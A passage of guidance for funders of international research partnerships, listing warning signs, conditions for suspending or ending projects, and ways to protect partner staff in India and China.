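- wants the money to go to a person or organisation that isn't in the agreement;
- asks to call a grant a consulting fee;
- suddenly removes the foreign partner's name from its website;
- asks for attack code or unpublished model details that the project doesn't need.

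A partner may remove a name simply out of fear, so the funder should ask why by whatever means the partner considers safe and should not publicise the answer.

The grant agreement should set out in advance when to suspend or end the work. The funder should halt payments on the day it learns that a partner has lost its permission or joined a sanctions list. If police question anyone about the project, both sides should stop exchanging data until a local lawyer has advised that person, and the funder should offer to pay for the lawyer if the law allows. The funder should end the project if the partner can no longer publish unwelcome results, or if officials demand the names of confidential participants.

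Stopping the work can also hurt the partner's staff. A suspended Indian group can't freely use its foreign money, so its reserve for final salaries has to come from Indian donors. In China, the university should have its final report ready to file within the 30-day deadline, because otherwise the local team would have to answer to the police after the foreigners have left.
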